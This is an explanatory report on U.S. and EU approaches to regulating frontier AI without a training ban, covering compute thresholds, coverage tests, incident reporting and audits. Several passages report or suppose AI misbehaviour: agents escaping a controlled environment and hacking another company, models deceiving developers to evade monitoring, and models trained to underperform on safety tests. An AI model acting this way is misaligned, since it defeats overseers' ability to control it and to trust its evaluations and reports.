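# Regulating AI without a training ban: choosing, designing and enforcing other rules

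## What a training ban is, and what other rules are possible

A training ban is a law that prohibits training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a stated size or capability, either temporarily or permanently. The United States has no such law, though a bill containing one has been before Congress since September 2026. Governments can also restrain AI by making companies publish their safety practices, report accidents and admit outside auditors. They can require official approval before a model is released, order a company to switch a model off, or rely on the courts to make companies pay for damage. These rules would range from a light burden on the industry to something close to a ban in effect.

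### How a training ban would work

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly run text or other data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. A company releases a model when it gives outsiders access, either through an online service or by publishing the weights. Use covers whatever the trained model does, and it often starts before release, because companies test new models and put them to work in-house. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most powerful models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, and handing it to an outside tester does not count. A duty that began only at deployment, so defined, would leave a company free to train a model and run it internally.

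Legislators usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train it. One such operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). For the common kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Each token requires about two operations per weight to produce an output and about four more to work out the corrections to the weights. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

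A compute cap is a training ban that applies only to training runs above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer can calculate a run's total before training starts, and an inspector can check that figure against the hardware. For example, if a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a company with 30,000 such chips would have to run all of them for about 96 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is hard to hide from a chip supplier or an electricity company. However, compute is only a proxy for danger, because a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

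The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before Congress, combines a compute cap with a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would impose a pause on systems at or above 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Afterwards, developers would need federal approval before deployment, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This part of the bill is a temporary training ban followed by licensing, a requirement to get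 official approval before training, releasing or using a model.

The permanent part of the ban sets its limit by capability. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach human level. No developer can calculate in advance whether a model will meet this definition. Companies find out what a model can do largely by training and then testing it, so a capability limit either takes effect after the banned system exists or relies on a proxy such as compute.

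The word "match" also sets a low threshold. Sanders announced his plan on the day OpenAI released its model Astra. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) noted that OpenAI's president thought Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which roughly means human-level ability in every area. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists further criteria in the bill, including the ability to access secured systems without authorization. If that ability alone were enough, the ban might cover existing systems.

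### Why people look beyond a ban

Many people who would like AI development to slow down think a ban is unachievable. In Washington, the obstacle is partly the number of votes needed. Cappelletti reported that the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard. Any federal rule that Trump dislikes faces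 the same obstacle, but it is greater for a ban because milder bills attract Republicans. The FRONTIER Act, for example, had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring.

Foreign competition is the harder obstacle. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) describes an objection as the writer Scott Alexander had put it, that a slowdown would mainly affect the United States and its most careful companies, so reckless developers elsewhere would reach advanced AI first. A worldwide agreement would remove that worry but looks very hard to get.

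Grace replies that restraint is ordinary. People have held back nuclear energy, human cloning and the genetic modification of food, all of which she thinks had substantial economic value. Many countries restricted cloning without explicit coordination. Her examples show that economic value alone does not make a technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence that a worldwide cap on training could work, because few of them involved a rival state that expected a decisive advantage from going ahead. The closest match is nuclear weapons. Grace counts non-proliferation as an impressive case of coordination, and the spread of nuclear weapons did slow, but nine states now have them.

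Some heads of AI companies have said that they would join a pause if everyone else did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office on another of his bills, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying so. Sceptics doubt that anyone can get everyone to join.

Other people think a ban would do harm even if a government could get one. Grace collects several versions of this view. One is that safety research works best on models close to the dangerous kind, so an early halt wastes the time it gains. Another is that advanced AI would help against other threats to human survival, so a delay would prolong them. A ban is also blunt. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a guide for legislators, lists as a basic trade-off that interventions get blunter the further upstream they fall. Training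 is far upstream, so a cap stops the model that would have helped to design a medicine along with the one that would have attacked a power grid. Grace's own list includes a cautionary example. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while by her figures the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. How much weight the objection deserves depends on how likely a catastrophe is without the pause and on whether anyone would use the time well, and people disagree about both.

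Some people who favour a ban also work on lesser rules. Representative Ro Khanna co-sponsored the Sanders and Casar bill and, according to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring, plans a separate bill against models that can improve themselves, which would last until federal safeguards are in place. One practical reason to proceed in steps is that a ban needs officials who know which companies are training what, and a reporting or audit law would put those officials in place. Grace adds that people in this debate tend to dismiss any regulation that would not obstruct every dangerous project, even though a partial delay may still be worthwhile.

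A national AI law could leave less regulation in place than before if it preempts, or displaces, state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt frontier development first, so that a slow Congress has time to write good law. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), reported the start of the group's campaign in the week of 4 December.

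### How many a rule covers, and how hard it bears

People debating these rules often confuse how broad a rule is with how severe it is. A targeted rule applies to a few named actors, models, uses or harms, while a broad rule covers many actors or uses, whatever their individual risk. A severe rule, which critics often call draconian, has heavy penalties, few exceptions or intrusive monitoring.

The word "targeted" can make it easy to confuse how many companies a rule covers with how strict it is. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill's "targeted approach" because it would apply only to a handful of companies, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is narrow in that sense, but it would be strict with the companies it covers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend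 a company's development, release or internal use of a model by emergency order.

All four combinations exist. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is targeted and mild. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a summary by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, but it does not restrict what they build.

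The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is targeted and severe. It would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose computing power would cost more than $100 million. A company that disobeyed a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum fine, a company that earns $500 million a year from its system would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days.

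Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, is an example of a broad and mild law. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the effects. Far more firms build such systems than train frontier models. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Colorado had delayed the law's start until June 2026 at the earliest. Still, an impact assessment may burden a mid-sized software firm more than publishing a framework burdens OpenAI.

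The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced on 25 March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop the construction of new data centers, including those that would never run a dangerous model, until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Such a severe rule need not be unpopular. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring.

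The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is severe, with prison terms of up to 20 years, but its scope puts it in more than one cell. Its pause would bind only developers above the compute threshold, while its permanent prohibition would bind everyone.

### The main laws and bills in December 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction) broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* linked the incident to the AI Kill Switch Act. In September, ten House members from both parties cited such escapes when they urged their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills, ExecutiveGov reported in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

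The incidents made the bills more urgent but did not prompt all of them. The printed draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure.

| Measure | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union regulation | In force since August 2024; duties start in stages |
| California SB 53 | State law | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State law | Takes effect in January 2027 |
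| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Enacted; yearly audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill | In House committees since 23 July 2026; one of its authors is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal bill | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Federal bill with a training ban | In committee in both chambers since September 2026 |
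| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary agreement | Signed in September 2026 |

The White House Accord is the only item in the table that is neither a law nor a bill. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. According to the Associated Press, it consists mainly of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but does not rule out later regulation. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised earlier to stop or pause development if it outran their safeguards, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted when it announced his bill. Each company decided for itself whether that had happened, and could rewrite its promise.

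Congress has yet to pass any of the federal bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The midterm elections on 3 November changed the bills' prospects. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, Broadband Breakfast reported. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she may go on without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. If she does, the bill would lose some of the Republican support that sets it apart from a ban.

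In early December the Associated Press still found no consensus on what a final law should contain, or on whether it should displace state laws. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January. Sanders intends to reintroduce his, TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

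## Deciding whom the rule covers

Every AI rule needs a test that companies can use to determine whether the rule applies to them. Lawmakers have tried or proposed four main tests, based on a model's training compute, the developer's size, the model's measured abilities, or how people use the model. The choice of test determines what evidence a regulator has to collect and which developers the rule misses. Each test leaves out some developers who might do great harm and covers others who almost certainly won't.

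### Training compute

The simplest test is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the rule applies. The FRONTIER Act sets it at 10^26 FLOP and the EU AI Act at 10^25. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, gives the usual case for a compute threshold. Among models of the same type, ability closely tracks training compute, and compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest models also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold spares small developers without a special exemption.

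To apply the test, a regulator needs to know how many parameters (another word for weights) a model has and how many tokens the developer trained it on. For 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the formula 6 × N × D gives

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP

or about 10^26. Such a model is almost ten times over the EU threshold. It is also one percent under the FRONTIER Act's, and a developer who wanted to keep it there would only have to avoid training it slightly longer.

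Lawyers can also argue about what counts as training. The formula covers the main run, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite estimates that this later stage had grown from about 1 percent of the total to between 10 and 20 percent. They list questions that a statute would have to settle, including whether to count the computing that produced artificial training data, runs that crashed and restarted from an earlier point, and techniques that the developer tried and abandoned. Another is whether training ever ends if a model keeps learning from its users after release. The FRONTIER Act settles part of this by counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other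 substantial modification. Its definition contains nothing about artificial data or abandoned attempts. If two states resolved such points differently, the law could cover a model in only one of them.

An outsider also can't determine training compute by examining a finished model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Where developers publish no details, it has to estimate the compute, in some cases from benchmark scores. A regulator would therefore need the power to demand the developer's records.

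A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because developers keep building bigger ones. About two public models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, when Kumar and Manning (2025) wrote *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Their median forecast was 24 by the end of 2026, 47 by the end of 2027 and 81 (90 percent interval 45 to 148) by the end of 2028. Their 2028 median for the EU's threshold was 165. They projected the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release. They divided that share among large and small models in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023.

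The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's intervals, but this is a weak test because the method's parameters came from the same years. The forecast also includes models that developers might offer only in China, and it leaves out obscure models. Still, even at the forecast's low end, a threshold that covered two models in 2025 would cover dozens by 2028, many of them well behind the best models by then.

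Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit an agency with a fixed staff. But the threshold would rise whenever a larger model appeared, so a new model could be exempt even though an equally capable one was covered the year before.

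### Why compute thresholds erode

Conversely, dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so the compute needed for a given capability falls. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / g^t FLOP after t years.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
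|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If the training compute needed for the capability falls threefold each year, it will still be slightly above the EU threshold after two years. If it falls sixfold each year, it will be less than a third of the threshold.

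Nobody knows which row is right. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a figure of about 3 times a year, derived from the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He reports that published estimates run from 1.1 to 300, partly because developers rarely disclose their compute and researchers have to fit lines through only a few points. The 60 in the last row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which measured how quickly the cheapest model at a given level of ability gets cheaper. That is close to what a legislator needs to know, but the figure depends on subjective weights for the different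 levels.

Small developers may gain less than these numbers suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress to a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. In one comparison, which Ho describes, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, developers who stay small benefit less, and the threshold erodes more slowly than the headline figures imply. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

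Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of BERT, an early language model, and took 3 percent of its training compute. At that ratio, someone could make a near copy of a 10^26 FLOP model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. BERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not carry over, but the FRONTIER Act leaves a gap whatever the ratio is. The company that trained the large model remains a frontier developer, yet its safety framework need only apply to models above the threshold. An outsider who distils a small model from the large one's answers may never come under the law.

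Developers can also spend more compute when a model is in use. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers and does better the longer it runs. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained its new flagship with less compute than the model before it, because it had focused on further training a smaller model.

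*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none bases any duty on the computing done when a model is used. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including this computing in any measure of performance. That would be awkward to write into law, because customers help decide how long a model runs, and its developer can't certify the total at release.

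*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who for these reasons considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A government could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but the rule would then cover far more models, most of them harmless. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. Lowering the threshold also can't work forever. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that compute rules would fail altogether if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. Until then, the compute test works best as a first filter. Regulators can use it to decide where to look, but not to establish that everything below the threshold is safe.

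### Company size

Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, would regulate AI companies instead of models. They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker. Drug regulators can approve products one at a time, because a drugmaker rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory in good condition. Bank regulators supervise the bank itself, because its products can become risky overnight if it fails.

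Some of the dangers don't belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method that a company guarded badly, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models could also be dangerous together, for example if a company has a very capable agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. A rule applied to each model separately could miss the combination.

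Regulating the company also avoids a dispute about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. If each new model triggers a disclosure, someone has to decide which of these changes make a new model. A company-based law could require a report at regular intervals, plus another whenever the company takes a step that might greatly increase risk.

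Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest an illustrative trigger of $1 billion in yearly spending on research and development of general-purpose AI. The regulator would look at accounts, which officials know how to audit. The test would wrongly include a company that spends heavily on models that lag behind the best, and it would miss a small team with an unusually efficient method. If dangerous capabilities became cheap to develop, it would also miss everyone else who developed them while spending less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that last problem, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

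A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already address this in banking and labour law by adding together companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such splitting to be especially obvious in an industry with so few leading firms, five to ten in the United States when they wrote.

They also expect a company-based threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, but recent growth in spending makes that less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a company goes from $1 billion a year to $10 billion in 20 months. If the next tier of developers grows at a similar rate, a $1 billion threshold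 will soon cover them too.

The FRONTIER Act combines compute with company size. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July 2026 has three tiers.

| Tier | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
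| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

The money is totalled over the preceding 36 months, across affiliated companies, and recalculated on the first day of every month. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor. Very large ones would also be assessed by independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses for the purpose.

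A company moves up a tier only if it meets both money tests, which leaves a gap. Ball's own draft of a federal law, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company that spends large sums on research and plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence. A developer like that could spend $20 billion and still fall outside the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers if it and its affiliates took in no more than $50 million over three years.

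Ball's draft avoids the gap by giving each duty its own trigger. Companies that spend heavily on research must disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks, and companies with many monthly users must publish a model specification, which describes how their models should behave. Safe Superintelligence would come under the first duty only. Character.AI makes popular companion chatbots but probably spends too little on research to count as a frontier developer, so it would come under the second.

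The July text also contains drafting slips. It gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", which taken literally is 260 operations. It defines an affiliate as a company connected to another through an intermediary, which a court might read as excluding a subsidiary that the developer owns directly.

### Measured capability

Compute and spending only approximate what a model can do, so a rule could instead apply to any model that tests show can carry out a serious cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop such a definition with the industry. A capability test would cover an efficient small model that a compute threshold misses and exempt a large but harmless one.

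The regulator would have to rely on test results, which are hard to interpret, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. A bank that uses AI to predict who will repay a loan can compare the predictions with what borrowers did. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators give it sample questions, which often look little like real work. The rule could therefore wrongly cover a model that passes a written test on viruses but is no help in a laboratory, and miss one that fails a hacking test but succeeds after a user writes better instructions or fine-tunes it.

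A rule that applied only after a test found a dangerous ability might also start too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such abilities would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. The rule would give developers a reason not to test for these abilities, because a developer who never looked would have no result to report. A less scrupulous developer could train its model to do badly on the official test.

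Both problems shrink if some other test determines who must run the evaluations. The FRONTIER Act uses compute and money to determine which companies must write a safety framework. In the framework, a company must explain how it judges whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company gains nothing by not looking for such capabilities, because the law already covers it.

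### Use

A use-based rule applies when somebody employs AI for a listed purpose, such as hiring or lending, whichever model they use. Wang and colleagues favour such rules. The same general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants. The stories may expose children to unsuitable material, the drafting may leak a client's secrets and the screening may discriminate. These uses share only the model's technical properties, so a rule meant for all of them has to rely on something like compute, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of any of these harms. A hiring regulator can instead check which applicants a system rejects, under existing discrimination law.

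The drawback is that the regulator has to watch every firm that uses AI, and the legislature has to define each use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance or other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A narrower definition would be easier to evade. If the rule covered only final decisions, an employer could let the software rank the applicants and have a manager approve the top of the list.

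Rules on use also miss dangers that arise before anyone outside the company uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give deception as an example. A model that tends to deceive people acquires that tendency in training, and a customer who buys it later is unlikely to notice and may even be the victim. A rule about lending or hiring also would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that escaped and hacked Hugging Face.

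A law regulating uses of AI could close part of the gap by listing a developer's own testing and internal work as uses. But enforcing it would require inspectors inside a few AI companies, which is much the same as regulating the developers. Rules on use and rules on developers mostly suit different harms. A lender can prevent discrimination in its own lending, but only the developer can keep an untested model from escaping.

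### How the EU AI Act combines the tests

The European Union put both kinds of rule into one law, the EU AI Act. The first part sorts uses of AI into risk classes. It prohibits a short list of uses, including social scoring, the untargeted collection of faces from the internet to build databases, and most attempts to infer people's emotions at work or school. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, are legal but carry duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has postponed those duties. Some other uses require only disclosure, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine. Most remaining uses carry almost no duties under the Act.

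The second part applies to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The Act's definition, which Wang and colleagues quote, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers must document these models, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on another developer's model, the firm is responsible for the tool and the developer for the model.

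Under the EU AI Act, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Center for Data Innovation notes are defined by comparison with the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily apply that comparison, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The developer can try to prove otherwise, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold. In the EU, compute is therefore evidence of capability. The FRONTIER Act uses its compute threshold as the definition, so officials could not apply the rule to a dangerous model below it.

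*The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a corporate lawyer's essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), points out that the prohibitions in the first part apply to selling a banned system, putting it into service or using it, so a company may still build one.

### Definitions by outcome

The same essay deals mainly with proposals that use none of the four tests and instead prohibit whatever could cause human extinction. It argues that such a rule can't take effect until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. This is slightly overstated, because a ban on what "could" cause extinction applies before any harm occurs, and courts do punish people for creating dangers that never led to harm. The main difficulty is proving that something could cause extinction.

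Suppose a prosecutor charges a company with training a system that could cause extinction. The prosecutor's expert puts the chance at 5 percent, and the company's expert says it is close to zero. There is no past extinction to check either estimate against, and the statute sets no minimum probability. The judge would also have to ask whether the company could have known, before it started training, that it was about to break the law. In the United States, a criminal statute too vague to give fair warning may be invalid. The prohibition has no effect if the judge resolves these doubts in the company's favour, but almost any large model might be illegal if the judge resolves them against the company.

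Courts handle vague terms such as "reasonable care" every day, but the essay argues that society can absorb a wrong verdict in an ordinary case and could not survive one about AI. It proposes copying nuclear controls, which rely on measurable precursors such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The AI equivalents might be the ability to copy itself without help or to acquire resources on a large scale. Using these would bring back the problems of capability tests, because inspectors cannot measure a model's ability to copy itself the way they can weigh plutonium. A precise list can also fail to achieve its purpose. The United States banned assault weapons from 1994 to 2004 partly by listing features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers sold similar rifles without them.

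An outcome can still be useful in a law that uses another test to decide whom it covers. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control. A company knows from its compute and accounts that the law covers it, and from the definition which dangers its safety framework has to address. Lawyers could still argue about what was foreseeable, but the argument would be about the quality of a company's precautions, which courts have long experience judging.

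## Requiring disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

The lightest duty a law can put on an AI company is to disclose what it is doing. California, New York and Illinois now require this of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would add private inspectors who judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. These rules work mostly through information, so they depend on companies and inspectors reporting truthfully and on somebody acting on the reports.

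### What a developer must do in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Each of them must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and what it does about models that might get around its oversight during internal use. The law leaves the content to the company. For example, the company must describe its approach to having outsiders assess its models, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. Once the framework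 is public, the company must follow it. It must also review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The report is due by the time the model is released, so outsiders may have no time to read it and object beforehand. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

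Models that a company uses only in-house don't require a transparency report. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and the public has no right to see them.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

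The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline, and California's is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only other incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

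OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked another company, but no injuries were reported. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it didn't have to report the incident to California, unless the agents had deceived it in the way the state's law describes. The FRONTIER Act's definition omits the injury requirement, so it would cover any loss of control of a frontier model and any theft of its weights.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated information about reported incidents. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

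SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

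These protections don't cover employees who go to a newspaper or engineers outside the safety teams. Those engineers have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects people who report illegal conduct. Much of what could go wrong at an AI company is legal, so the statute may not help someone who has noticed a danger of that kind.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53 after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The RAISE Act mainly adds a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. It has no whistleblower section of its own and requires no outside audit.

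Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), its 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone it by leaving its investigation unfinished. From January 2027, large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless they keep a disclosure statement on file with the state that lists their ownership, locations and a contact for regulators.

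The biggest change is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028. The auditor must have shown expertise in frontier model safety and have no financial conflict of interest. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a summary and a redacted version, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

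| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must have a framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

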